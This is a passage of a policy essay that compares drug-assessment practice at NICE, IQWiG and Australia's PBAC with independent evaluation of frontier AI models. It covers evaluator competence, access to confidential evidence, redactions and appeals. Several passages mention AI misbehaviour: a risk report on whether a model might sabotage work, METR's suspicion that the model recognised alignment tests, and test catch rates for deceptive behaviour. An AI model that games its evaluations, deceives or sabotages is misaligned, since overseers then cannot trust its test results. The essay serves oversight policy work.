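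External assessment groups probably also share an outlook, because they rely heavily on health economists who learned similar methods. NICE deals with this by leaving the decision to a committee that includes doctors and members of the public.

### Options that could ease the shortage

#### University centres

Universities could run AI assessment centres under contracts like those of NICE's assessment groups. Five years of guaranteed funding would let a centre train new people and criticise a developer without fearing for its income. The centres would be well suited to reviewing safety cases and checking the statistics behind a developer's claims. They would probably find it harder to attack a new model's safeguards at three weeks' notice, because that takes a lot of computing power and up-to-date skills. AI companies also fund university research, so the contracts would need to restrict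 that funding.

#### Secondments

A developer could lend an engineer to an evaluator for six months. The engineer would bring recent knowledge that nobody outside the industry has, but would know they were going back to their employer. Secondees could safely explain how training systems work or help build testing tools, but they shouldn't evaluate their own employer or its competitors.

#### Higher pay

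Most American civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000, which is less than half of METR's top offer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to exempt a designation body from government salary caps. There is a precedent in medicine, where Congress in 2016 allowed the FDA to pay some scientific staff well above the normal scale. But METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" and is still short of people. Higher pay would help evaluators recruit from each other long before it increased the total number of experts.

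#### Mixed teams

An evaluator could put former developers on a team with security researchers, statisticians and specialists in the harm under study. The former developers would know where to look for problems, while people without ties to the company being evaluated would make up the majority and sign the conclusions. Members of such a team would also be less likely to share one outlook. The team would take longer to assemble, and every member might need a security clearance for weapons tests.

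#### Certification

Evaluators could also have to prove their competence. Kalkar and colleagues propose a professional certificate, which evaluators would earn by passing proficiency tests and renew periodically. Some of the tests would be hidden among their normal work. An organisation could become an IVO only if its staff had up-to-date certificates.

There is demand for some form of certification for evaluators. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that companies using AI told Fathom they had no reliable way to judge the quality of independent assurance. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a central body to accredit evaluators. But the institutions that would set and run the certification tests don't exist yet. They would also need to update the tests quickly, and the two-year renewal cycle of the privacy certificate that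 Kalkar and colleagues use as a model would probably be too slow. If today's evaluators wrote the tests, they might certify the people who think most like them.

#### Blind re-testing

In blind re-testing, a second team repeats some of an evaluator's work without knowing the original result. This can reveal bias, carelessness or lack of skill, and nobody has to work out the first team's motives. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the designation body check a random selection of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and those that attract credible complaints.

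Re-testing a small random sample of evaluations can deter evaluators from toning down their findings. If an evaluator does 40 evaluations a year and tones down five, re-testing four at random has a 43% chance of including at least one of the five. Re-testing eight raises the chance to 69%, and re-testing four a year for three years raises it to 81%. This assumes that the second team would notice the problem, which is less likely if its members have the same training and outlook as the first.

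Having a second team repeat a fifth of all evaluations would take up scarce experts' time, but it would probably protect the public better than excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer. It would also allow more flexible rules, so that an evaluation body could, for example, hire someone who left a developer 18 months ago and have the second team check that person's work more often.

### Measuring whether an evaluator is still competent

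An evaluator can lose its best people and still produce reports that look much the same, but staffing figures would give some warning. It could publish its vacancies, how many staff leave for the companies it assesses, how many applicants it rejects because of conflicts of interest, and how long ago its technical staff last worked on a frontier model. It could also report the person-weeks spent on each evaluation and how many questions it had to leave unanswered, as the Exeter group did with four of its seven depression products.

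The results of reviews are harder to interpret. If NICE's groups had raised companies' estimates by a median of only 10% instead of 32.7%, the groups might have become less competent, or companies might have started submitting more honest figures. An AI evaluator that finds fewer problems each year could likewise be getting worse at finding them, or the models it evaluates could be safer.

Planted flaws would help to separate these explanations, because the testers know how many there are. If an evaluator found 45 of 60 planted flaws one year and 33 of 60 equally difficult ones the next, its work would probably have got worse. The testers would also have to plant harder flaws as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. An evaluator could therefore keep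 finding 75% of the flaws designed for 2026 while missing most of what was wrong with a 2028 model.

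## Access to confidential evidence and the right to publish

Even a team that can find most planted flaws will miss a real one if the developer does not show it the relevant records. A company can let an evaluator see a piece of evidence, rely on it in a finding, or publish it, and companies often grant some of these rights but not others. For example, METR could use evidence about Anthropic's research that Anthropic then removed from the public report.

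An evaluator has to guess if it can't see the evidence. If it can see the evidence but can't use it in its findings, it may know that a claim is false and be unable to say so. If it can use the evidence but can't publish it, readers have to trust the findings because they can't check them against the evidence.

### The reboxetine case

Reboxetine is an antidepressant that went on sale in several European countries from 1997, but the FDA declined to approve it. Pfizer acquired the drug when it bought the original maker. Germany's Federal Joint Committee later asked IQWiG whether reboxetine helped patients.

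IQWiG asked Pfizer for a complete list of its published and unpublished trials, but Pfizer didn't provide one. IQWiG's staff searched other sources and worked out that there had been at least 16 trials, with about 4,600 patients. They found usable results for only about 1,600 of those patients.

In its preliminary report of June 2009, IQWiG found no proof that reboxetine was beneficial. It could have combined the published results, which were fairly encouraging, and added a warning, but the missing results could easily have overturned a favourable conclusion. IQWiG also publicly accused Pfizer of concealing data. It couldn't force Pfizer to release the data, but the Federal Joint Committee could stop the statutory insurers from paying for the drug. Pfizer then released most of the missing results.

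Dirk Eyding and colleagues, most of them at IQWiG, published an analysis of the fuller data, *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression*, in the *BMJ* in 2010. It covered 13 trials comparing reboxetine with a placebo, with SSRIs (the most widely used antidepressants) or with both. Data on 3,033 of the 4,098 patients (74%) had not been published before.

With these data included, reboxetine was not significantly better than a placebo at producing remission, the near-disappearance of symptoms. The odds ratio was 1.17, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.91 to 1.51, so the trials were compatible with either a modest benefit or a slight disadvantage. Reboxetine did worse than SSRIs, with an odds ratio of 0.80. If 50 of 100 patients went into remission on an SSRI, about 44 of 100 would on reboxetine. Patients on reboxetine also had more side effects than those on a placebo, and more of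 them stopped treatment because of side effects.

The published data alone overstated reboxetine's benefit over placebo by up to 115% and its benefit relative to SSRIs by up to 23%, and understated its harms. Eyding and colleagues had an interest in showing that IQWiG's fight had been worthwhile, but they used the manufacturer's own trial results.

Germany's Federal Joint Committee decided in 2010 that statutory insurance should stop covering reboxetine. Britain's medicines regulator reviewed the drug in 2011 and left it on sale because it judged that the benefits still outweighed the risks. The full data didn't settle every disagreement, but the two countries were no longer relying on only a quarter of the evidence.

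In 2011 the German Network for Evidence-based Medicine gave IQWiG's drug assessors an award for pressing companies to release trial data. According to IQWiG (2011), the jury was especially impressed that a scientific organisation had sought public attention to fulfil its obligations. IQWiG's then director, Jürgen Windeler, said the award would have been impossible without his predecessor, Peter Sawicki.

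### When missing evidence should count against a claim

While the data were missing, IQWiG said that reboxetine had not been shown to be beneficial, not that it was useless. German law now applies a similar rule to new medicines. If a company's dossier is late or incomplete, the added benefit counts as unproven, so the company has a strong reason to submit a complete one.

A refusal can also suggest that a claim is false. How strongly it does so depends on whether the company would have released the evidence if it had been favourable:

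chance that the claim is true after a refusal = chance that it is true and the company refuses ÷ total chance that the company refuses

Suppose an evaluator thinks a developer's safety claim has a 50% chance of being true. It expects the developer to refuse to share the evidence 10% of the time if the claim is true, and 70% of the time if it is false. The chance of a refusal is then 40%, made up of 5 percentage points from cases where the claim is true and 35 from cases where it is false. A refusal should therefore lower the evaluator's estimate that the claim is true from 50% to 12.5%.

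But suppose the evidence includes instructions for making a weapon, and the developer would withhold it 80% of the time whether or not the evidence supports its claim. The evaluator then learns nothing about the claim from the refusal, and the chance that the evidence supports it stays at 50%. The evaluator should still report the claim as unproven, because no outsider has checked it, but shouldn't hint that the developer is hiding bad news.

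Companies might object that an evaluator could demand everything and then treat any refusal as suspicious. The evaluator can mostly avoid this by stating in advance what evidence each claim needs. It is harder to ensure that a finding of "unproven" has consequences. In Germany an unproven benefit can cost a company money, whereas OpenAI can keep using a model internally after an evaluator calls its safety unproven. A law could help by barring developers from relying on a claim in a safety case until an outsider has examined the evidence.

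### What NICE keeps from its readers

NICE removes the parts of a company's submission that the company marks as confidential from the public documents, but the committee and the external assessment group work from the complete version. Since a court ruling in 2008, NICE has also had to give companies a working copy of the economic model to examine.

Much of this secrecy protects discounts, and it also has to cover figures that would reveal them. Suppose a course of a new drug has a list price of £50,000, current treatment costs £8,000, and the new drug adds 0.8 QALYs. If NICE published a cost of £40,000 per QALY, anyone could multiply that by 0.8 and find that the new drug costs £32,000 more than current treatment. The NHS must therefore be paying £40,000 for it, a discount of 20%.

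Companies may offer the NHS a bigger discount if other countries can't see it and ask for the same, so the secrecy probably saves money. But it makes NICE's decisions much harder to check. Readers couldn't tell whether Enhertu's cost per QALY was £36,000 or £60,000, so patients couldn't judge whether a small price cut would have been enough, or whether NICE or the company was being unreasonable.

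Secrecy about clinical results is harder to defend. In a 2021 audit in *BMJ Open*, Leeza Osipenko found that redaction was common in NICE's documents and extended to clinical data, including data on side effects. Doctors need these results when they start prescribing a drug, even if the company wants to save them for a journal article.

The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, has more control over what companies can keep confidential. It began publishing companies' clinical reports in 2016. A company can propose redactions to protect commercial secrets, but it has to justify them, and the agency decides. In the first year, the agency accepted only 24% of the proposed redactions, and about 0.01% of the 1.3 million pages it published contained commercial redactions. Companies evidently ask for much more secrecy than they can justify, but checking their requests takes a lot of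 staff time. The agency suspended most of this publication in 2018, around its move from London to Amsterdam, and didn't resume it until 2023.

### The terms AI evaluators have accepted

AI evaluators have to negotiate their rights with the companies they evaluate, and have accepted quite different terms.

| | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR's review of an Anthropic risk report |
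|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | A handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, training data, records and staff | The unredacted report and other materials |
| What it can publish | Its own report, subject to redactions, but no results on internal-only models | Two reports, subject to redactions and limits on what staff say | Its own review, including disagreements |
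| What it can say about gaps | What it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions | How redactions and missing confirmations affected its conclusions, and which questions it couldn't assess | What the public version leaves out, in outline |

#### Redactions

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can read it before publication and request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce can contest a request and can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

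Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, usefully bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind such a finding, and most of Apollo's evidence will be confidential.

An evaluator could expose one-sided redaction without revealing the evidence by publishing how many favourable and unfavourable pieces the company redacted. Suppose a draft contains 50 pieces of confidential evidence, of which 25 support the company's claims and 25 count against them. If the company redacts four of the favourable pieces and 20 of the unfavourable ones, readers should be suspicious. The company might have a good reason for the difference, but it would have to explain it.

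#### Models that OpenAI uses only internally

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction, because the main argument for embedding evaluators is that a model can do harm before its release. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's tests catch 90% of deceptive behaviour in a released model but only 50% in an internal one. It could publish only the 90% figure. The report would be accurate but would make the tests look much better than they are.

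The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would get both figures. Transluce doesn't say whether it could publish the lower figure after OpenAI released the model. A right to publish it then would be an easy improvement and would place little burden on OpenAI.

#### What employees say

Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This attestation rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and an evaluator shouldn't present unverified claims as findings.

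Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a month. OpenAI has a reason not to confirm this. Apollo could look for proof in the monitoring records, if it has access to the right ones, but it can't search OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would learn much more if Apollo could also say what the statement was about and how serious it would be if true.

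OpenAI told NPR that there is a process for getting official statements about things evaluators learn informally. A deadline would make that process more useful. If OpenAI neither confirmed nor corrected a statement within two weeks, for example, Apollo could publish it as an unconfirmed report.

#### Time to fix problems

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before the public hears about them. This is one of seven principles the company published for outside assessors in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Similarly, security researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly.

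The custom of waiting 90 days before publishing makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but for other findings it mostly delays bad news. Leading developers release models so often that readers could learn about a model's problems only after its successor has been released.

#### A reviewer who sees the full report

METR has also worked under a simpler arrangement, in which the company writes a risk report and an outsider reviews the full version. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR reviewed both the report's argument and the redactions for the public version, so readers know that someone outside the company has seen what was removed.

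METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak and suspected that the model had recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests. METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic revised the report after METR's first review. METR reviewed the new version, published both reviews, and recommended the first to readers because it addressed the report as METR originally received it. Publishing both reviews lets a company correct its mistakes without hiding that it made them, and other evaluators could easily do the same.

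### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, is partly about what employees may tell an evaluator. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

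Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR.

The other two cases look different. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff hadn't completed her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three also deny leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information.

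Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

Outsiders can't tell whether Korbak shared something he shouldn't have or OpenAI punished him for being properly candid. A company has to be able to dismiss people who give away its secrets. But when it won't say which disclosure broke which rule, its other employees are likely to tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

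Written rules would protect both sides. The company could list what each contact may share and name someone who can quickly answer questions about the rest. It could also promise not to treat an honest disclosure to an evaluator as misconduct if the evaluator is bound to keep it confidential. An outside arbitrator could decide disputed cases. If the company removed an evaluator's main contact during an assessment, the evaluator should be free to report it.

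### Which secrets deserve protection

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, but often an evaluator can publish the finding without the dangerous detail.

| Information | Case for secrecy | What the evaluator could publish |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and how the company guards them | Very strong; a thief could run the model without safeguards | Whether security met a stated standard |
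| Test questions and answers about weapons | Very strong, and unlikely to weaken soon | The kind of test, the score and the threshold |
| An unrepaired way round safeguards or monitoring | Strong until the company repairs it | How serious it is at once, and details after a fixed period |
| Training methods | Mainly commercial, though governments may fear copying by rival countries | Whether the method supports or weakens a safety claim |
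| Names of employees and users' private data | Strong, to protect the people concerned | What happened, without identifying anyone |
| Failure rates, monitoring gaps and breaches of company policy | Usually weak | The figures and the breaches |

Suppose a company monitors only 60% of what its models do internally. An evaluator should publish that figure, which is of little use to an attacker, but keep the list of unmonitored systems confidential because it could help an attacker a lot.

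Results on unreleased models are a harder case, because announcing that a secret model can hack banks might make it a target for theft. Thieves can already guess, though, that leading developers have models worth stealing. Publishing a broad range instead of an exact score, or waiting a few months, would deal with most of this risk, so it does not justify a permanent ban on publication.

### Publishing more without giving secrets away

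Transluce will use AEF-1 to record the conditions of its pilot. A common checklist makes it much easier to compare a six-week visit to one company with a longer visit to another. But evaluators fill it in themselves, and it can miss conflicts of interest such as discussions about a job. An evaluator may also disclose a bad restriction but have no power to change it.

In *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer, Mick Yang, Anka Reuel and Stephen Casper proposed a standard summary to accompany an evaluation and give readers more context. They found that most existing reports left out important information, such as conflicts of interest or the kind of access the evaluators had. An audit card covers the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how others can review the work. It could also list refused requests, the number of redactions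 on each side of the argument, and how long the company delayed publication.

Some findings need more than one version of the report. In Germany, the Federal Joint Committee already publishes most of each drug dossier, including detailed results, while the full trial reports stay in a confidential section that IQWiG can read. In a 2015 study, IQWiG's staff found that the documents from this process reported results more completely than journal articles, trial registries or regulators' reports.

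An AI evaluator could similarly write a public report, a fuller one for vetted researchers and a complete one for a regulator. Awkward conclusions might then appear only in the confidential versions, so the public report should contain every conclusion, even if some of the evidence is left to the other versions. Transluce's terms would not meet this standard if its most important result concerned an internal-only model.

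Secure rooms let evaluators read sensitive material without taking it away, but poor equipment can limit how much they can check. In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed a GlaxoSmithKline trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers. The company let them read about 77,000 pages of patient records, but only through an awkward remote viewer, and they checked the records of only 93 of the 275 patients. They still found that the drug was ineffective and harmful, contrary to the original article. An AI evaluator may have to search millions of transcripts, so it would need to run its own software in the room. It would also need to be able to take its conclusions out.

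Sending the complete report to a regulator would ensure that someone with power over the company reads it. Transluce's unredacted findings will go only to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can't compare OpenAI with its competitors. California already requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers write those summaries themselves.

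The antidepressant reboxetine shows why disclosing evidence privately to regulators isn't enough. European regulators had seen at least some of the unpublished trials when they approved the drug, but doctors still had to rely on the published ones. A regulator that receives full AI evaluations should therefore have to warn the public when the redacted version is misleading. It could also rule on disputed redactions, as the European Medicines Agency does, instead of leaving the final decision to the company.

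## Appeals and court challenges

Evaluators make mistakes, and a company that loses sales because of one should be able to complain to someone other than a minister. An appeal lets people who didn't make the original decision correct an error, and it gives the losing side a fair hearing. Agencies limit the grounds for appeal so that a company that dislikes one committee's judgment can't have another committee reconsider everything.

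### How a NICE appeal works

NICE accepts appeals on three grounds: that it acted unfairly, that it exceeded its powers, or that its recommendation was unreasonable given the evidence it had. McPhail and Bubela (2023), in *Should Canada adopt managed access agreements in Canada for expensive drugs*, point out that English courts review public bodies' decisions on similar grounds.

In a NICE appeal, unfairness means an unfair process. Under the agency's *Making an appeal*, excluding relevant data would be unfair, but considering the data and reaching a conclusion the company dislikes would not. A recommendation is unreasonable if it is obviously wrong or illogical. The makers of Enhertu, for example, could not have won an appeal just by arguing that their survival curve was better than the assessment group's. They might have had a case if the committee had adopted a third curve without letting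 them comment on it.

Appellants can't submit new evidence or analyses. Anyone with new data has to ask NICE to review the guidance instead. Appellants must also explain what they did about any unfairness when they first noticed it, which discourages companies from holding back a complaint in case they lose.

Only consultees can appeal. These organisations and experts formally take part in the appraisal, and they include the drug's maker, national patient groups, professional bodies, NHS organisations and the health department. Makers of competing drugs usually take part as commentators, who cannot appeal.

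Consultees have 15 working days to appeal after NICE sends them the final draft. A NICE non-executive director removes points that fall outside the permitted grounds for appeal or are not arguable. The rest go to a panel of five, four of whom are independent of NICE, according to NICE's *Guide to the technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeal process* (2023). The panel has a chair from the health service or the patients' side, one other member from each, one from the life sciences industry, and a NICE director who didn't screen the appeal. The health secretary approves the pool of members.

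NICE's *Appeal panel membership* lists senior staff from Novartis, Johnson & Johnson and UCB among the industry members. Their presence is easier to defend than the industry's seat on Australia's PBAC, because the panel checks whether NICE followed its rules and doesn't set them, and because one industry member can't outvote the other four.

Hearings are normally online and open to the public. The panel asks the questions, so a company's lawyers can't cross-examine the committee. If the panel upholds a serious complaint, it sends the guidance back to the committee, which may correct the fault and reach the same conclusion. The panel can't approve the drug itself. A party that is still unhappy can ask the High Court for a judicial review within three months.

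### Who appeals, and how often they win

Between March 2019 and March 2024, NICE published 416 pieces of guidance and received appeals on 30, or about 7%. NICE's *Changes to appeal period for technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals* reports that 23 of the 30 concerned guidance that did not recommend the technology.

In *The Second Coming of the Nice Appeal Process*, Carr and Macaulay (2021) counted 114 NICE appeals up to December 2020. They found public information on 39 appeals in NICE's programmes for single treatments and for very rare diseases. Of these, 38% succeeded on at least one point, 23% failed at the panel stage and NICE rejected 21% before that stage. The others were cancelled or unfinished. Just under half of the successful appeals led NICE to recommend a drug it had previously refused. Carr and Macaulay both worked for Precision Advisors, a consultancy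 for drug companies, so they had a commercial reason to present appeals as worth trying.

In *A Review of the Outcomes of NICE Health Technology Appraisal Appeals*, consultancy researchers Illingworth, Ruane and Tallentire (2020) identified 11 cases since 2010 in which NICE had finished reconsidering a drug after a successful appeal. NICE recommended the drug in six cases and refused it again in five. Companies may have cut their prices during the reconsideration, so the six recommendations don't mean that the original refusals were mistakes.

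Winning an appeal often depends on how NICE treated the company. *When the Outcome of an Appraisal Is Not NICE* (O'Day, Campbell and Meyer, 2017), an earlier review of 87 appeals, found that appellants argued unreasonableness more often than unfairness, but unfairness arguments were slightly more likely to succeed. An agency can often avoid losing on unfairness by sharing its evidence and consulting again when it changes its position.

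#### Why lenient findings go unchallenged

If 60 of NICE's 416 pieces of guidance were refusals, probably an overestimate given how often it approves drugs, then appeals would have followed 38% of refusals and 2% of the other guidance. Some of the seven appeals against the other guidance may also have sought wider access, because NICE counts a drug as recommended even when it restricts the drug to certain patients, and those left out may appeal.

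Few people have a reason to appeal when NICE is too generous. The company and the patients who get the drug are pleased, and the patients who lose other care rarely know why. NHS organisations could appeal on behalf of the patients who lose care, but competing drug companies usually can't appeal.

Since June 2025, anyone who wants to appeal a favourable recommendation has had to notify NICE within five working days. This lets NICE publish most approvals two weeks sooner, which is good for patients waiting for those drugs. Appeals against favourable recommendations are rarer than other appeals, and the change makes them harder. Three of the four patient groups that responded to NICE's consultation opposed it.

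One-sided appeals give an agency a reason to approve drugs in close cases. If each appeal took 20 days of staff time, then at the appeal rates in the example above, a refusal would add nearly eight days of work on average and an approval less than half a day. An AI evaluator would face stronger pressure of this kind, because the few companies it assesses can all afford good lawyers.

### Two cases about what an agency must disclose

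#### Eisai and the locked model

In 2006 NICE restricted access to Aricept and two similar drugs for Alzheimer's disease. Eisai, which makes Aricept, had received only a read-only copy of the economic model behind the decision, so it couldn't change an assumption and see how the result changed. For example, it couldn't test whether the cost per QALY would fall sharply if patients benefited for a few months longer.

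Eisai took NICE to court. The High Court found for NICE on five of the six claims, according to BioCentury's *U.K. court favors Eisai in AD ruling* (2008), but Eisai appealed over the model used in NICE's appraisal and won. The Court of Appeal held that the model was central to the appraisal and that Eisai needed a working version to criticise it properly. LAG, a legal publisher, notes that the court did not think the extra time and cost justified NICE's refusal to provide one.

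NICE had to give the working model to all consultees and allow them 42 days to examine it and comment, but the court did not tell NICE to recommend Aricept. PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* reports that NICE also had to pay Eisai's costs for the appeal and 60% of the company's costs for the original case. The House of Lords refused to hear a further appeal, and NICE accepted that it must release working models on request.

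Another drug company, Servier, soon challenged NICE over a model for osteoporosis drugs (*Servier Laboratories Ltd v NICE*, 2009). NICE explained that it had wanted to disclose the model but had promised confidentiality to the owner of essential data. An AI evaluator that uses another organisation's private tests could easily face the same problem. It should agree with that organisation at the start on what it can show a developer whose system fails the tests.

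#### Pfizer and the missing warning

Pfizer challenged the PBAC's refusal to recommend a subsidy for Viagra. The committee had doubted that doctors could limit Viagra to patients with a medical need, and thought the total cost to the government would be unacceptable. Pfizer argued that the committee wasn't entitled to consider that total cost.

The judges rejected this argument in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pfizer Pty Ltd v Birkett* (2001), but Pfizer won on another point. The committee had decided that Pfizer's forecast for Viagra was too low, partly because people had used an existing impotence drug much more than predicted. It hadn't told Pfizer that it would rely on this information. The judges called it a borderline case but decided that Pfizer should have had a chance to respond. They set aside the refusal and told the committee to consider Viagra again, without saying whether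 Australia should subsidise it.

#### Applying the rulings to AI tests

Eisai got the means to check the result, and a developer whose model fails an evaluation could reasonably ask for the same. But unlike a drug company, which can't alter its drug after reading an economic model, the developer could train its AI model on the test questions. The next version might then pass without being any safer.

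The evaluator could release the scoring code, the failed transcripts and a sample of the questions, and let an independent expert check the rest on the developer's behalf. Or it could release the whole test and never use it again, though good tests take a long time to build.

The *Pfizer* ruling raises a different problem when an evaluator works with several developers. The evaluator might doubt one company's safeguards because it has seen similar ones fail at a competitor. In fairness, it should tell the first company about the weakness, but it may have promised the competitor not to. A summary that doesn't identify the competitor would often be enough for the company to respond.

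The same principle would have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave no details of the security concern. Courts often let governments withhold secret evidence in national security cases, but a law could still require officials to give the company a summary or show the evidence to a security-cleared lawyer acting in the company's interest.

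### Australia's independent review

Australia agreed to create a review of PBAC refusals as part of its free trade agreement with the United States, which took effect in January 2005. A Parliament of Australia committee heard from many people who feared that the review would put more pressure on the PBAC. The health minister's working group on the review's design included PBAC members and representatives of Medicines Australia, the drug industry's association.

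The resulting mechanism is weak. The Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme's *Independent Review (PBS)* explains that only an applicant the PBAC has refused can request a review, and that the review can't consider new evidence. A convenor chooses a reviewer who has no conflicts of interest, and the company may not contact the reviewer directly. The reviewer's report then goes to the PBAC, which decides again.

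Companies have rarely used this form of appeal, although the PBAC declined to recommend 45 of 209 submissions in 2007 alone (Lopert, 2009, *Evidence-Based Decision-Making Within Australia’s Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme*). A refused company can instead apply again with better evidence, which usually makes more sense than asking the same committee to reconsider the old evidence.

Medicines Australia's *A Healthcare System for the 21st Century* (2023) called for a broader review mechanism or an independent appeals process. An appeal body that could overrule the PBAC would correct some errors the present system misses. It would also be an obvious target for lobbying, because a company would only have to persuade the appeal body to get its drug recommended.

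### Who would settle disputes about AI evaluations

In medicine, companies usually appeal against the evaluator, whereas embedded AI evaluators more often need to complain about the company, because it controls what they can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They propose a common way of describing kinds and levels of access, which would give an arbitrator more precise terms to enforce.

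Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes about access to an arbitration authority. Before testing, the evaluator would write down its question, its methods and the evidence it needs, and the designation body would check that the request was proportionate. A company that objected would have to suggest an alternative. If the two sides couldn't agree, the authority would make a binding decision. Such an authority could have settled the disagreement between Apollo Research and OpenAI over how much of a model's training Apollo should see.

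Technical disputes about findings would go to a "skilled IVO panel" of one or more evaluators who had no part in the original work. The common evaluation fund would pay for the panel, and any issues it couldn't resolve would stay visible in the record. The panel could run further tests, so it would go well beyond a NICE appeal.

Transluce has a much weaker route of appeal in its agreement with OpenAI. It first takes a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to the company's executives and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Nobody outside OpenAI and the foundation that controls it takes part in the decision.

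| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE appeal | The company, patient groups, professional bodies, the NHS and government | Unfairness, excess of powers or an unreasonable recommendation | A panel of five, but the committee reconsiders the drug |
| Australian independent review | An applicant whose submission the PBAC refused | The PBAC's reasons for refusing | The PBAC, after reading the reviewer's report |
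| Arbitration authority proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | Evaluators and companies | Access to information | The authority, with binding force |
| Skilled panel proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | Mainly companies that dispute a finding | Technical findings | Evaluators who did not do the original work |
| Transluce's agreement with OpenAI | Transluce | Access, redactions and other conditions | OpenAI, then a committee of its foundation's board |

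A company could also go to court. Judges can review the decisions of a public agency, but a dispute with a private evaluator would more likely be about breach of contract or damage to the company's reputation. Even a weak lawsuit could ruin a small non-profit evaluator. The "Great American" AI draft would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This protection seems reasonable if companies have a fair appeals process instead.

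### Deadlines for fast releases

If everyone used all the time that NICE's guide allows, an appeal with a hearing would take about 19 weeks from the final draft to the published decision. The committee might then have to reconsider the drug. A leading AI developer that releases a model every two months could release two more models in those 19 weeks.

An AI appeal body could work to much shorter deadlines. A developer might have five working days to challenge a finding, and the panel ten more to decide. Panel members would need to be on call, already hold any necessary security clearances, and consider only the disputed points.

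Disputes about access need to be resolved even faster, because a three-week argument would use up half of Transluce's six-week pilot. A company could have one working day to answer a request, and the arbitrator two more to rule on it. The evaluator should also get back any time it lost, because otherwise a company could benefit from delay even if it lost the dispute. If a company wrongly withheld records for a week, the assessment would run a week longer.

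### Challenging a clean result

Letting only developers appeal would make dangerous models more likely to pass. Suppose an evaluator wrongly passes 10% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and an appeal panel that repeats the tests is equally accurate. If developers appeal every failure, the share of safe models that fail drops from 10% to 1%, but the share of dangerous models that pass rises from 10% to 19% because each one has two chances to pass.

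If outsiders could also challenge every pass, the panel would have the final say on all the models, and both error rates would go back to 10%. The rates would be lower if the panel made fewer mistakes than the first evaluator, which is plausible because it would see the first evaluator's work and hear objections to it. This is a good argument for letting outsiders challenge passes, at least when the possible harm is serious.

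Outsiders would have trouble using such a right, however, because they wouldn't know what was in the confidential parts of a report. Competitors might also misuse it by filing complaints just to delay a release. Many American states face a similar problem in electricity pricing, where each household has too little at stake to fight a price rise. These states have a public consumer advocate who can challenge the utility on behalf of all households.

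An AI advocate could have a security clearance, read the full evaluation and appeal against a decision to pass a system. Researchers, users and company employees could send evidence to the advocate, who would decide which complaints deserved an appeal. The advocate's office should have a separate budget from the evaluator's, and its head should serve a single fixed term.

Kalkar and colleagues' proposal to repeat evaluations that attract credible complaints would do part of this job. But the designation body would choose which evaluations to repeat, and it might not want to draw attention to the failure of an evaluator it had approved. An advocate could insist that the body reexamine an evaluation even when it was reluctant to do so.

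Anyone with new evidence about a model should be able to ask for a new evaluation rather than having to appeal the old one. If a user finds a way around a model's safeguards a month after release, the evaluator may have made no error for an appeal to correct. Similarly, people with new data on a drug can ask NICE to review its guidance.

### Releasing a model during an appeal

NICE doesn't issue final guidance until any appeal is over, so a company whose drug was refused gains nothing from appealing unless it wins. An appeal against an approval makes patients wait for the drug. The same rule for AI would keep a model that failed its evaluation off the market during the developer's appeal. This seems right, since a developer could otherwise delay a ban for weeks by filing a hopeless appeal.

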